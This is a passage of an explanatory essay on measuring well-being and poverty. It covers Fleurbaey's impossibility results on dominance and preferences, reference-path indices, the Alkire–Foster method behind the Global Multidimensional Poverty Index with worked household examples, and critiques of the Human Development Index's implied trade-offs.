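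Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that a circle also arises if one principle decides first and the other applies only where the first gives no answer, whichever comes first. They also found that the conflict disappears when there are only two people and the total amount of each good is fixed. Whoever has more of everything then has more than half of everything. If person 1 has more than half of both goods in one state and less than half of both in another, she can't be indifferent between them. The conflict arises in the example because the totals differ. X contains 7 units of each good, while Y contains 3 units of mobility and 11 of education. With three or more people, the conflict returns even when the totals are fixed.

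Pattanaik and Xu (2007), in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, assume even less about preferences. They require only minimal respect for differences between the values of individuals, or between the norms of communities. Suppose that (1, 3) is a better life than (3, 1) for person 1, and that (3, 1) is a better life than (1, 3) for person 2. Person 1 is then better off with (1, 3) than she would be with (3.1, 1.1), since the extra tenths are too small to reverse this ranking. With (3.1, 1.1) she would have more of everything than person 2 has with (3, 1). Person 2 is better off with (3, 1) than he would be with (1.1, 3.1), and with (1.1, 3.1) he would have more of everything than person 1 has with (1, 3). These comparisons form another cycle, which arises for anyone who thinks a good life can differ even slightly between two people or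 two villages.

Resource metrics such as Pogge's face the same difficulty as Sen's approach. *Liberal resourcism problems and possibilities* (2013) finds that a theory cannot coherently compare people by dominance if it respects a person's own idea of the good life when comparing that person's possible situations.

These examples compare what people have, while the capability approach is concerned with what they could choose, so a capability theorist might object to them. Fleurbaey extended his results to sets of options. One set dominates another if, for every option in the second, the first has an option with more of everything. If person 1 in X can choose any life up to (4, 4), person 2 any life up to (3, 3), and so on for Y, each will choose the largest, and the circle reappears. Fleurbaey grants that a badly composed set of options does less harm than a badly composed bundle, because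 it leaves some choice. But he sees no reason why people's preferences should not influence what their options contain.

### What any index has to give up

Arneson's dilemma and the conflict over dominance are related, and Fleurbaey connects them with a theorem about any possible index. He describes a person's situation by two things, the bundle the person has and the person's utility function, which assigns a number to every bundle. An index ranks such situations from worse to better. He then considers three conditions:

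- **Pareto indifference.** A person who is indifferent between two bundles is equally well off with either.
- **Independence of irrelevant utilities.** Only the utility a person gets from the bundle they have counts, and not what they would get from others. Two people with the same bundle and the same utility from it are therefore equally well off.
- **Ordinal non-comparability.** Only the order in which a person ranks bundles counts, so doubling all of a person's utility numbers makes no difference.

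Independence and ordinal non-comparability together correspond to a condition in Arrow's 1951 theorem about combining individual rankings into a social one. Fleurbaey proved that an index meeting all three conditions must rank everyone who has something as equally well off.

The proof is short. The example shows how it works, by forcing a tie between person 1 with (4, 4) and person 2 with (3, 3):

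1. Person 2 values (3, 3) at 12. Multiply all his numbers by 4/3, so that the value becomes 16. He still ranks every bundle in the same order, so by ordinal non-comparability he is as well off as before.
2. Person 1 is indifferent between (4, 4) and (1, 5), which are both worth 16 to her. By Pareto indifference, she is equally well off with either.
3. Imagine a third person who values mobility and education equally, with the utility function 8/3 × (m + e). This person also gets 16 from (1, 5). By independence, person 1 and the third person are equally well off with that bundle.
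4. The third person gets 16 from (3, 3) as well and is equally well off with it, by Pareto indifference.
5. The third person and person 2, with his rescaled numbers, both get 16 from (3, 3). By independence they are equally well off.

Person 1 with (4, 4) is therefore exactly as well off as person 2 with (3, 3). The same result would hold even if person 2 had almost nothing, given a different third person and middle bundle.

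If we replace Pareto indifference with the condition that people are better off with a bundle they prefer, the conditions contradict each other. The same kind of chain then shows that whoever has the higher utility number is better off. If person 1 has 16 and person 2 has 12, person 1 is better off. Doubling person 2's numbers turns his 12 into 24 and makes him better off instead, but under ordinal non-comparability the doubling can't change who is better off.

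An index that drops Pareto indifference can ignore preferences and use common weights, which is perfectionism in Arneson's sense. An index that drops ordinal non-comparability can compare utility levels directly, which is welfarism. Fleurbaey also proved that an index that keeps independence must be perfectionist or welfarist if it meets either of the other conditions. Arneson was therefore right about every index that keeps independence. Roemer's third option requires dropping independence, so that facts about bundles people don't have can influence the comparison.

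Fleurbaey thinks this is reasonable, and state X illustrates his reason. An equal split there would give each person (3.5, 3.5), worth 14 to each of them. Person 1 prefers her own bundle, which is worth 16 to her, while person 2 prefers the equal split to his own, which is worth 12 to him. This seems a good reason to say that person 2 is worse off, but that reason depends on how they value a bundle neither of them has.

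### Keeping common weights

Most makers of metrics override preferences, though few describe it that way. The global poverty index and the ICECAP health questionnaire, for example, each apply one set of weights to everyone. If we give mobility and education equal weight, person 1 scores 8 and person 2 scores 6 in X, and in Y the scores are reversed. Dominance holds in both states, and the ranking isn't circular. But person 1's score falls from 8 to 6 between X and Y, even though she doesn't mind the change.

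In a slightly adjusted example, the index even counts an improvement as a loss. Suppose both people have (4, 4), and a council can instead spend the money on a course for person 1 and a bus pass for person 2, leaving them with (2, 5.9) and (5.9, 2). Each values the new life at 19.7 and the old one at 16. But with equal weights, both scores fall from 8 to 7.9, so an official who followed the index would refuse the change. Kaplow (2007), in *Primary Goods, Capabilities, . . . Or Well-Being?*, shows that theories that judge people by several kinds of means generally have this problem, because it is usually possible to make everyone better off by departing from them. He argues that this should trouble people who care about freedom, autonomy or consent, as well as welfarists.

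Capability theorists have a serious reply, which is that deprivation can shape preferences. A woman who has never been allowed to travel alone may rank mobility low for that reason. Sen's worry about lowered expectations was mostly about satisfaction, and the principle in the example uses only the order of her preferences, but hardship can change that order too. Fleurbaey and Trannoy also allow dominance where information about preferences is unreliable, as with postgraduate education in countries that have no market for it. They allow it too where using the information would be wrong, as with the black market in kidneys, which shows how much money poor people would accept for one.

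This reply justifies overriding some preferences, but not all of them. Person 2 could prefer getting about to studying without having been deprived or misled. Even preferences that look trivial from outside can have reasons behind them. Decancq and colleagues discuss David Clark's interviews with poor South Africans, many of whom valued Coca-Cola highly, partly because it helped them relax and made social life and friendships easier.

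### Giving up dominance, or most of it

We could instead rely only on preferences. We would then not conclude that person 2 is better off than person 1 in Y, even though he has more of everything. This avoids the circle but leaves no way to compare the two people. Comparing the utility numbers 16 and 12 would make person 1 better off in both states, but only if a unit of utility means the same for both people. It would also bring back the problem of the contented man in the wheelchair, who lost his claim to help because he was cheerful.

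Pattanaik and Xu (2024), in *Multidimensional Well-Being, Deprivation and Inequality*, take a less drastic option and keep dominance only for comparisons between the very well off and the very badly off. Suppose "very well off" means scoring at least 8 in both dimensions and "very badly off" means at most 2 in both. Nobody who wants more of each good could be indifferent between a life in the top group and one in the bottom group, so preferences can never lead from one group to the other and complete the cycle.

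Pattanaik and Xu find a similar problem in comparing people's freedom, and a similar solution. That solution may be nearly enough for measuring severe deprivation, where the aim is to distinguish people with almost nothing from people who are comfortable. But it cannot rank person 1 and person 2, who are in neither group in either state, or help decide exactly where poverty begins.

### Using a reference path

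Roemer's third option is possible if we compare people using bundles that neither of them has. Fleurbaey calls this the fairness approach, and one version draws on work by Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler in the 1970s. It starts with a fixed path of bundles along which both goods increase, such as (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3). For each person, we find the point on the path that they think is exactly as good as what they have. The person whose point is further along the path is better off.

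On the path of equal amounts, person 1 is at 4 in both states, since she values (4, 4) at 16, the same as each of her lives. Person 2 is at 3 in both, since he values (3, 3) at 12, the same as each of his. She is better off than he is in X and in Y. Doubling his utility numbers changes nothing, because (3, 3) is still as good for him as what he has. The index follows everyone's preferences without comparing how satisfied they are, as Roemer hoped.

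The index can violate dominance away from the path. In Y, person 2 has more mobility and more education than person 1, but the index ranks him below her. Fleurbaey proved that any index that follows everyone's preferences, whatever they are, can satisfy dominance only within a set of bundles where, of any two, one has at least as much of everything as the other. A rising path is such a set. He also showed that, given a technical condition about small changes, an index that follows preferences and satisfies dominance along a path must belong to the fairness approach.

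Someone has to choose the path, and the choice can determine who counts as worse off. Suppose it has three units of education for every unit of mobility, so it runs through (1, 3) and (2, 6). Person 2's point is then (2, 6), and person 1's is (1.6, 4.8), which she values at 16. Person 2 is now better off than person 1 in both states. The ranking switches when the path has 1.8 units of education for each unit of mobility.

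| Way of comparing | State X | State Y | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for everyone | Person 1 ahead, 8 to 6 | Person 2 ahead, 8 to 6 | People's own preferences |
| Utility levels | Person 1 ahead, 16 to 12 | Person 1 ahead, 16 to 12 | Dominance, and the rejection of welfarism |
| Path of equal amounts | Person 1 ahead, 4 to 3 | Person 1 ahead, 4 to 3 | Dominance away from the path |
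| Path with three times as much education | Person 2 ahead, 2 to 1.6 | Person 2 ahead, 2 to 1.6 | Dominance away from the path |

The path has to stay the same in every state we want to compare. If we used the equal split of what each state contains as the reference, as in the argument about X, the circle would return. The equal split in Y is (1.5, 5.5), which person 1 would prefer to what she has and person 2 would not. She would then be the worse off in Y, although he was the worse off in X.

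Economists have tried a version of this with money, called equivalent income. With good health as the reference, someone who earns 30,000 with chronic back pain, and thinks life would be just as good on 22,000 in good health, has an equivalent income of 22,000. According to Decancq and colleagues, a closely related idea was popular in applied economics in the 1980s but fell out of favour because critics argued that the reference values were arbitrary and could lead to inegalitarian conclusions. Good health is easier to defend as a reference than any particular mixture of mobility and education. Where no level of a good stands out in this way, whoever chooses the path has to defend it much as they would have to defend a set of weights.

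## The Global Multidimensional Poverty Index: counting overlapping deprivations

Giving everyone the same weights overrides some people's preferences, but it lets researchers compare millions of people whose preferences they do not know. The best-known measure of this kind is the Global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI). The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, a research centre at the University of Oxford, launched it in 2010 and update it every year. It covers more than a hundred developing countries and counts people as poor when they are deprived of several basic things at once, such as food, schooling and clean water.

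Most international poverty figures use income instead. The World Bank, for example, counts the people who live on less than 3 dollars a day. Alkire and Santos (2013), in *Measuring Acute Poverty in the Developing World*, follow Sen in calling this the indirect method, because it measures whether people could afford what they need, while the direct method measures whether they have it. The two methods can give different results because of conversion factors, price differences, and public services that are often not sold on the market. A family with enough money may live where there is no safe water to buy. Alkire and Santos, who designed the MPI, offer it as a complement to income figures, not a replacement.

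Separate statistics for water, food and schooling also cannot show whether the same people lack all three. Suppose half of a country's people lack clean water and half are undernourished. These national rates would be the same whether everyone had exactly one of the problems or half the people had both and the other half neither. The Human Poverty Index, which the MPI replaced, used national figures, so it would also be the same in both cases. Alkire and Santos take all the indicators for each household from the same survey, which preserves the overlaps. A dashboard of national rates, the format the economist Martin Ravallion prefers, leaves them out.

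### From deprivations to a single number

The arithmetic comes from Sabina Alkire and the economist James Foster. Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, proposed a family of measures that use two kinds of cutoff, one within each dimension and one across dimensions. The MPI uses the simplest member of the family:

1. Choose the indicators. Data on all of them must exist for the same person or household.
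2. Set a deprivation cutoff for each indicator.
3. For each person, record a 1 for every indicator in which they fall below the cutoff and a 0 for every other.
4. Give each indicator a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
5. Add up the weights of each person's deprivations to get a deprivation score.
6. Set a poverty cutoff. Anyone whose score reaches it is poor.
7. Set the scores of everyone who is not poor to zero.
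8. Divide the number of poor people by the population. This is the headcount share, H.
9. Average the scores of the poor people. This is the intensity of their poverty, A.
10. Multiply the two to get the index, M = H × A.

M also equals the sum of the poor people's deprivation scores divided by the number of people in the whole population. It is 0 if nobody is poor and 1 if everybody is deprived in every indicator.

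The poverty cutoff in step 6 was the main novelty. Many earlier measures used a union rule, which counts people as poor if they are deprived in even one dimension. With a long list of dimensions, this can make most of a population poor, and Alkire and Foster point out that a single deprivation may have a cause other than poverty. An intersection rule (unrelated to Sen's intersection approach) counts only people who are deprived in every dimension, so it would leave out someone who is healthy but deprived in every other dimension. Alkire and Foster allow any cutoff between these extremes. Some researchers had already used intermediate cutoffs in practice. *Poor Britain* (1985), for example, counted people as poor if they had at least three of 26 deprivations.

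Step 7, which Alkire and Foster call censoring, follows from the principle that a measure of poverty should not depend on how people who are not poor are doing. A similar principle applies within each person's life, so more schooling above the cutoff does not lower an undernourished man's score. Nussbaum would agree with both principles, but she would not add shortfalls together, as the method does in step 5.

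The scores respect a weak form of dominance. Someone who has at least as much of everything as another person never gets a higher deprivation score. But the two can get the same score even if one has more of everything, because differences on the same side of a cutoff do not count.

### The ten indicators

The original indicators came largely from the Millennium Development Goals, governments' targets for 2015. UNDP and the Oxford centre revised five of the ten definitions in 2018, partly to fit the Sustainable Development Goals that followed. International agreements and the contents of existing surveys therefore did much to determine which deprivations the index counts, a choice that Nussbaum would base on an argument about dignity. The table condenses the current definitions from *The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) 2025* (Alkire, Mishra and colleagues, 2025).

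| Dimension | Indicator | A household is deprived if | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Nutrition | Any member under 70 whom the survey measured is undernourished | 1/6 |
| Health | Child mortality | A child under 18 has died in the past five years | 1/6 |
| Education | Years of schooling | No member old enough to have finished six years of school has done so | 1/6 |
| Education | School attendance | A child is out of school before the age for completing class 8 | 1/6 |
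| Living standards | Cooking fuel | It cooks with solid fuel, such as wood, dung, charcoal or coal | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Sanitation | It has no improved toilet, or shares one with other households | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Drinking water | It has no safe source, or needs 30 minutes or more to walk there and back | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Electricity | It has none | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Housing | The floor, roof or walls are of inadequate materials, such as earth or cardboard | 1/18 |
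| Living standards | Assets | It has no car or truck, and at most one of eight goods, including a radio, a telephone, a bicycle and a refrigerator | 1/18 |

Adults are undernourished if their body mass index is below 18.5. Children under five are undernourished if their height or weight is more than two standard deviations below the median for their age. Each person is assigned all of their household's deprivations. This rule was necessary because of limits in the data, and it hides differences between household members.

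The poverty cutoff is one third, or 6/18. UNDP's *MPI 2025 FAQs* (2025) explains that a household can reach it with two deprivations in health or education, with one of these and three in living standards, or with all six in living standards.

Some critics have called the deprivation cutoffs too low, especially for Latin America. Alkire and Santos accept that the index leaves out many people who are poor by the standards of their own societies. They intended it to measure acute poverty by a standard that applies everywhere, and recommend that countries also build their own indices.

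### Four households

Suppose a village has twenty people in four households.

| Household | People | Deprivations | Score | Poor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Nutrition (3/18), school attendance (3/18), cooking fuel (1/18) | 7/18 | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | Cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, housing, assets (1/18 each) | 5/18 | No |
| 3 | 6 | Child mortality (3/18), years of schooling (3/18), all six in living standards (6/18) | 12/18 | Yes |
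| 4 | 5 | None | 0 | No |

Households 1 and 3 are poor, so 11 of the 20 people are poor and H is 0.55. Five of them have a score of 7/18 and six have 12/18, so their average score, A, is (5 × 7/18 + 6 × 12/18) ÷ 11, or about 0.54. Multiplying H by A gives M = 0.297, which means the poor people in the village suffer about 30 per cent of all the weighted deprivations that its 20 inhabitants could suffer.

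Household 2 contributes nothing to this figure, although it has more separate deprivations than household 1. Including its score would make M 0.353. UNDP and the Oxford centre publish a separate count of people who are "vulnerable" to poverty, meaning those with scores from one fifth up to one third, which would include household 2. They also count people with scores of one half or more as severely poor, a group that includes household 3.

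### What changes the index

H alone does not reflect some changes in the lives of poor people. If household 1 loses its electricity, H stays at 0.55 because the household's members were already poor. But their score rises to 8/18, A rises to 0.57 and M rises to 0.311. Alkire and Foster use the term dimensional monotonicity for this property, that M rises when a poor person becomes deprived in another indicator.

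The same property can reverse a comparison between countries. A 2022 survey found that 47.2 per cent of people in Tanzania were poor, compared with 45.1 per cent in Senegal in 2023. But the average score of poor people was 46.9 per cent in Tanzania and 50.2 per cent in Senegal, so M was 0.221 in Tanzania and 0.226 in Senegal. Alkire and colleagues conclude that Senegal is the poorer country. The gap is small for figures from two sample surveys, and UNDP does not rank countries by M, because their surveys date from different years.

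M requires only yes-or-no data. A survey might code sanitation as 1 for an open field, 2 for a shared latrine and 3 for a private toilet. Averaging these codes would assume that the two steps are equally large, and changing the 3 to a 10 would change the average even though nobody's sanitation had changed. M depends only on which side of the cutoff a household is on, so the choice of codes does not affect it.

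Alkire and Foster also define measures that reflect how far people fall below a cutoff. If the cutoff is six years of schooling, someone with two years has a gap of 4/6, or 0.67, and someone with five years has a gap of 0.17. One measure multiplies M by the average gap among the deprivations of poor people. Another squares the gaps first, giving 0.44 and 0.03 here, which gives larger shortfalls more weight. These measures need data with meaningful distances between values, and there is no obvious distance between a mud floor and a cement one. The MPI therefore does not use gaps, and it treats an adult with a body mass index of 18 the same as one with an index of 14.

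#### Splitting the index by indicator and by group

Each indicator's contribution to M is its weight multiplied by the share of the population who are both poor and deprived in it. In the village, 55 per cent are poor and cook with solid fuel, which adds 0.031 to M. Another indicator, child mortality, adds more, 0.05, because its weight is three times as large, although 30 per cent are poor and live in a household where a child has died. The ten contributions add up to 0.297.

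This makes it possible to compare what poverty consists of in places where M is similar. *Multidimensional Poverty in Least Developed Countries* (Alkire and Selden, 2026) compares two districts of Lesotho, Butha-Buthe, where M is 0.120, and Mohale's Hoek, where it is 0.124. Undernutrition accounts for a far larger share of M in Butha-Buthe, while households where nobody has completed six years of school account for a larger share in Mohale's Hoek. A government that looked only at M might give both districts the same programme.

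M can also be broken down by group, because a population's M is the average of its groups' values, weighted by their size. If households 1 and 2 live on a hill and households 3 and 4 by the road, M is 0.216 for the nine people on the hill and 0.364 for the eleven by the road, and the weighted average is again 0.297. Alkire and Selden report that 27.8 per cent of children in the 2025 data were poor, compared with 13.5 per cent of adults. Since household members share a score, this means only that children live in poor households more often than adults do.

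#### What the index leaves out

M does not reflect how deprivations are spread among poor people. Two poor households of five people each would give the same H, A and M whether they both scored 12/18 or one scored 6/18 and the other 18/18, although in the second case one household would be deprived in every indicator. Alkire and colleagues separately publish the variance of poor people's scores to show this inequality. The variance is zero for the equal pair and 0.11 for the unequal pair.

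Making an index sensitive to inequality usually means losing some other property. *A rank-dependent multidimensional deprivation index* (2023) presents an index that responds to inequality but can't be broken down by group and by dimension in the standard ways, so the paper derives other breakdowns instead. For an official deciding where to send food or build a school, the simpler standard breakdowns may well be more useful than sensitivity to inequality, provided that someone also looks at the variance.

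The poverty cutoff can also favor helping people who are less deprived. Suppose the village can afford to remove one deprivation of weight 3/18. If it gets the children of household 1 back into school, that household's score falls from 7/18 to 4/18. Its members are no longer counted as poor, so the calculation drops their other deprivations too, and M falls from 0.297 to 0.2. If the village instead gives an adult in household 3 the missing years of schooling, that household's score falls from 12/18 to 9/18, and M falls only to 0.247. The second option helps more people, and they are worse off, but an official judged on M would do nearly twice as well by choosing household 1.

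The reverse happens when people fall into poverty. If household 2 loses its electricity, its score rises from 5/18 to 6/18 and all four members become poor. M rises by 0.067, six times what the new deprivation would add by itself, because their five older deprivations now count as well. This may not matter for describing poverty in a country, but it makes changes in M an unreliable guide to how much a decision affects a particular household.

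### How the weights were chosen

The MPI gives a child's death in the past five years the same weight as one child being out of school, or as an earth floor, no electricity and a charcoal stove together, though few parents would consider either as bad as a child's death.

These ratios follow from giving each of the three dimensions one third of the total weight and dividing that third equally among the dimension's indicators, not from comparing a child's death with an inadequate floor. Health has two indicators and living standards has six. If the designers added a seventh indicator to living standards, the weight of each would fall from 1/18 to 1/21. A child's death would then count as much as three and a half living-standards deprivations instead of three, without any change in judgment about how bad a death is.

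Alkire and colleagues defend the equal thirds by arguing that the three dimensions are of "roughly equal normative importance" for policy. Alkire and Foster add a practical argument from the economist Anthony Atkinson and his co-authors, who said that a set of indicators is easier to interpret if none matters vastly more than the others. Alkire and Foster also treat the choice of weights as a value judgement that should remain open to public criticism, and their method works with any weights. These are reasonable arguments for the equal thirds, but they give less support to each indicator's weight, which depends on how many others share its dimension.

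The child mortality indicator is also unusual because it records an irreversible event. It applies to household 3 for five years after the death. The household's score then drops from 12/18 to 9/18, even if its members' lives have not changed. Until 2018, the Oxford centre's version of the index counted deaths from any time in the past. The revision introduced the five-year limit so that the index would reflect recent progress in reducing child deaths. The 2025 figures for nine countries still included deaths from any time because their surveys had not recorded the dates.

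To see how much the weights matter, we can give each dimension in turn half the total weight and the other two a quarter each, keeping the poverty cutoff at one third.

| Dimension with half the weight | Household 1 | Household 2 | Household 3 | H | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one third each) | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.297 |
| Health | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.292 |
| Education | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.292 |
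| Living standards | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.392 |

Putting more weight on health or education hardly changes M and leaves the same people poor. Putting half the weight on living standards makes household 2 poor and moves it above household 1 in the ranking. Household 3 has the highest score in every row, even though it is not worse off than household 1 on every indicator. If these four sets of weights were the only reasonable ones, Sen's intersection approach would rank household 3 as the most deprived and leave households 1 and 2 unranked relative to each other.

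Alkire and Santos tested how stable the 2010 results were when they changed the parameters of the index, and concluded that it was reliable enough to use alongside global income figures. They were testing their own design, but most of the survey data and computer programs are public, so others can repeat the tests. Their conclusion is about results for whole countries, where mistakes about particular households can cancel out. It gives less support for using the score to decide whether household 2 qualifies for help.

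### The 2025 and 2026 results

UNDP's *2025 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI)* (2025) covered 109 countries with 6.3 billion people and put the number of poor people at 1.1 billion, more than half of them children. Alkire and Selden found that half of the poor lived in the least developed countries, a United Nations category of low-income states with severe structural obstacles to development. In those countries, 49.7 per cent of people were poor, and the poor had an average deprivation score of 50.4 per cent. In the other countries the figures were 11.4 and 42.0 per cent, so M was about five times as high in the least developed countries.

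According to the October 2026 update, UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026), 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries are poor, or 18.9 per cent, compared with 18.3 per cent a year earlier. The total has risen for the first time since the index began. Sub-Saharan Africa has 616 million poor people, just over half of its population.

UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) reports a rise of 51.5 million people on a like-for-like basis. Of these, 15.8 million come from 95 countries that had no new survey. For those countries, statisticians applied the share of people who were poor in the last survey to a newer, larger population estimate, so this part of the rise contains no new information about living conditions.

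UNDP attributes the remaining 35.7 million to a combination of changes in the share of people who are poor, changes in population, and differences in the indicators that successive surveys covered. It gives no separate figure for any of them, so readers cannot tell how much of the rise comes from people's lives getting worse.

Surveys do not all collect the same data, and the differences can affect the results. If an older survey weighed only children under five and a newer one also weighed women, more households will be recorded as having an undernourished member even if everyone eats as well as before. To compare years within one country, UNDP and the Oxford centre publish separate harmonised estimates, using only information that both surveys collected. By these estimates, 33 of 89 countries have halved M in under 15 years.

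Poverty trends differed among the 13 countries with new surveys. In Egypt, Nepal and Tajikistan, both the number of poor people and their share of the population fell. In Angola and Zambia the share fell, but the population grew so fast that the number of poor people rose. UNDP also singles out Nigeria, where poverty fell during the 2010s and then rose in the 2020s, by share as well as by number. Given its size, Nigeria probably accounts for much of the 35.7 million, although UNDP does not say so.

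The yearly total also lags behind events. The 2025 update used surveys from 2013 to 2024, and over a third of the poor people it counted lived in countries last surveyed before 2019. The calculation assumed that the share of poor people in each country had not changed since its survey. A rise in the published total can therefore reflect something that happened years ago, and the effects of a crop failure this year may not appear until the next survey.

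### Whether it measures capabilities

Alkire and Foster say that their method embodies Sen's view of poverty as capability deprivation, and they interpret M as a measure of "unfreedom". The method would work with data about what people are able to do, but the MPI's ten indicators record other things. Being well nourished and attending school are achieved functionings. A completed education is the result of schooling years earlier. Electricity, clean fuel, a solid floor and a refrigerator are resources that help people do and be other things. UNDP acknowledges as a limitation of the index that its indicators may reflect outputs or inputs instead of capabilities.

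The inference from these facts to a claim about capability is stronger for some indicators than for others. Parents do not choose to lose a child, and a stunted three-year-old did not choose to eat less, but an adult might. If Sen's person who fasts for religious reasons had a body mass index below 18.5, her whole household would count as deprived in nutrition. That alone would give the household a score of 3/18, half the poverty cutoff. Requiring several deprivations at once therefore makes it less likely that someone will be counted as poor because of a free choice, which may be the best argument for reading the MPI as evidence about capabilities.

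The inference is weakest for resources because conversion factors affect what people can do with them. A household with a bicycle and a radio is not deprived in assets, regardless of who is allowed to use them. Similarly, a school-aged girl counts as attending school whether or not she learns to read.

A low score is also weak evidence that someone has many options. A woman who eats well, finished school and lives in a brick house with electricity and running water can score zero even if her husband will not let her work, travel or see her friends. Nussbaum would say she falls below the threshold in bodily integrity, affiliation and control over her environment, none of which the ten indicators cover. UNDP says it left empowerment out for lack of data. Some of the surveys include questions for women about empowerment in some countries, but comparable information on men's empowerment and on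 political freedom does not exist.

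## The Human Development Index and the case for dashboards

The Human Development Index (HDI), which UNDP has published since 1990, is older and better known than the MPI. It compares countries by their national averages, so it doesn't show how any particular household is doing. The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq, who founded the Human Development Reports, wanted a rival to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. He wanted the new index to reflect Sen's view that development expands what people can do and be. Sen helped him design it but at first doubted that one number could represent so much. Haq thought only a single number could compete with GDP for attention.

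### How UNDP calculates it

The index covers health, knowledge and the standard of living, which UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) measure by life expectancy, years of schooling and national income per person. The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract 20 from life expectancy at birth and divide by 65. A life expectancy of 20 gives a score of 0, and 85 gives 1.
2. Divide the average years of schooling among adults by 15, and the years that a child now starting school can expect by 18. The average of the two is the education score.
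3. Take the logarithm of income per person and rescale it so that 100 dollars gives 0 and 75,000 gives 1. Every doubling of income then adds about 0.1, whether it is from 500 to 1,000 dollars or from 20,000 to 40,000.
4. Multiply the three scores and take the cube root, which gives their geometric mean.

Suppose a poor country, P, has a life expectancy of 60 and an income of $1,000 per person. Its adults have 4.5 years of schooling on average, and its children can expect 9. Its scores are 0.615 for life expectancy, 0.4 for education and 0.348 for income, which give an HDI of 0.441.

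Until 2010, UNDP used the arithmetic mean of the three scores, which would give P 0.454. It changed the formula because an arithmetic mean treats the dimensions as perfect substitutes, so a gain in one makes up for an equal loss in another, however low the other already is. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 has the same arithmetic mean as a country with 0.6 in all three. The geometric mean gives the uneven country 0.545 and the even one 0.6. The geometric mean is also 0 for any country with a score of 0 in one dimension.

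### The value of a year of life

Whatever formula UNDP uses, it implies a rate of exchange. If a country's life expectancy falls by a year, some rise in income will bring the index back to where it was, and that sum is the value the index puts on the year. With the geometric mean, the index stays the same if the income score rises by the same percentage as the life score falls. For small changes, this gives:

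value of a year = income × ln(income ÷ 100) ÷ (life expectancy − 20)

In P, the index's implied value for a year of life is 1,000 × 2.30 ÷ 40, or about 58 dollars. Suppose that R, a rich country, has an income of 50,000 dollars and a life expectancy of 80. A year of life in R is worth about 5,180 dollars. R's income is 50 times P's, but the implied value of a year of life is about 90 times as high.

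The arithmetic mean would value a year of life expectancy at about 10 per cent of income everywhere, which is 102 dollars in P. The geometric mean multiplies that share by the ratio of the country's income score to its life score. The 2010 switch to the geometric mean therefore lowered the value of a year in countries that scored lower on income than on life expectancy, as most poor countries do.

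Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, made this calculation for the new index and found that the geometric mean lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country, an extra year of life expectancy was worth $0.51 per person, less than 0.3 per cent of average income. It was worth $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest value was over 17,000 times the lowest, although average income in the richest country was only 460 times that in the poorest. Under the new index, a policy that shortened life expectancy in Zimbabwe by a year and raised average income by $0.52 a year would count as progress in human development.

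The figure for Zimbabwe is so low partly because UNDP's minimum for the income scale was close to Zimbabwe's income. In 2010 the minimum was 163 dollars, the lowest income in UNDP's data since 1980, and Zimbabwe's income was about 176. A country that close to the minimum has an income score near 0, so a few cents raise the score by a large percentage. If the minimum had been 100 dollars, as it is now, a year of life in Zimbabwe would have been worth about 3.70 dollars, which is still very little but more than seven times as much.

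*Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) found that the index valued an extra year of schooling at many times its economic return. Today's formula values one more year of average adult schooling in P at about 190 dollars, more than it values three extra years of life for everyone. This ratio comes from dividing years of schooling by 15 and years of life by 65, and from P's low score in education. UNDP never claimed that people value schooling and life in this proportion.

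### The replies

Francisco Rodríguez, an economist who defended the HDI for UNDP, argued that the trade-offs were irrelevant to the index and that it was "incorrect" even to calculate them. *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (Ravallion 2010) pointed out that Rodríguez also criticised the old index for having constant trade-offs, a criticism that makes sense only if trade-offs matter.

Ravallion seems right about this. The trade-offs affect how the index describes countries, even if it does not advise any government to trade years of life for 51 cents. If life expectancy in P fell by two years, a 13 per cent rise in income would offset the loss in the index, and growth of a little over 4 per cent a year would produce that rise in three years. With the arithmetic mean, income would have to rise by about 23 per cent.

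Another reply concerns Ravallion's proposed alternative, an index from a family that the economist Satya Chakravarty had developed. These indices add up the three components after scaling each one so that further gains count for less. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* argues that they have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but rank countries less sensibly. The article traces each fault to particular axioms and shows how to build an index that avoids both faults. Most people know the HDI as a yearly league table, so the quality of its rankings counts in its favour, though it does not help anyone who uses the index to judge whether a single country is making progress.

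### The case for separate indicators

Ravallion concludes more broadly that researchers should publish the indicators separately, as a dashboard. One reason is that a composite index contains weights that nobody would defend if they saw them. Ravallion expected most users of the 2010 HDI not to realise how little value it placed on longevity in poor countries, and UNDP's reports had never discussed the trade-offs explicitly. The same objection applies to the MPI, where a child's death counts as much as three deprivations in living standards.

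Combining indicators also loses information. A country with P's income, a life expectancy of 46 and an education score of 0.615 has the same HDI as P, but its people live 14 years less and score much higher on education. A health minister would want to know that. A dashboard shows life expectancy and education separately, and can take each figure from the best source available, even if one covers children and another covers the labour force.

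A dashboard's drawbacks appear when its indicators move in different directions. If life expectancy falls while schooling improves, a dashboard cannot show whether the country is better off overall. Officials with one budget still have to choose between a clinic and a school, and in choosing they apply their own weights. No set of weights can be neutral between people with different preferences, so a dashboard leaves the choice of weights to its readers. That is an advantage when citizens debate the weights in public, but less of one when an official sets them in private.

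Sen and two other economists, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean-Paul Fitoussi, led a commission on these questions that reported in 2009. It named eight dimensions of the quality of life, including health, education, personal relationships and security, and criticised large, eclectic dashboards for giving no overall picture. It asked statistical offices to collect data on how the dimensions are connected in each person's life, so that others could build different indices, but did not choose one index itself.

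### Two villages with the same dashboard

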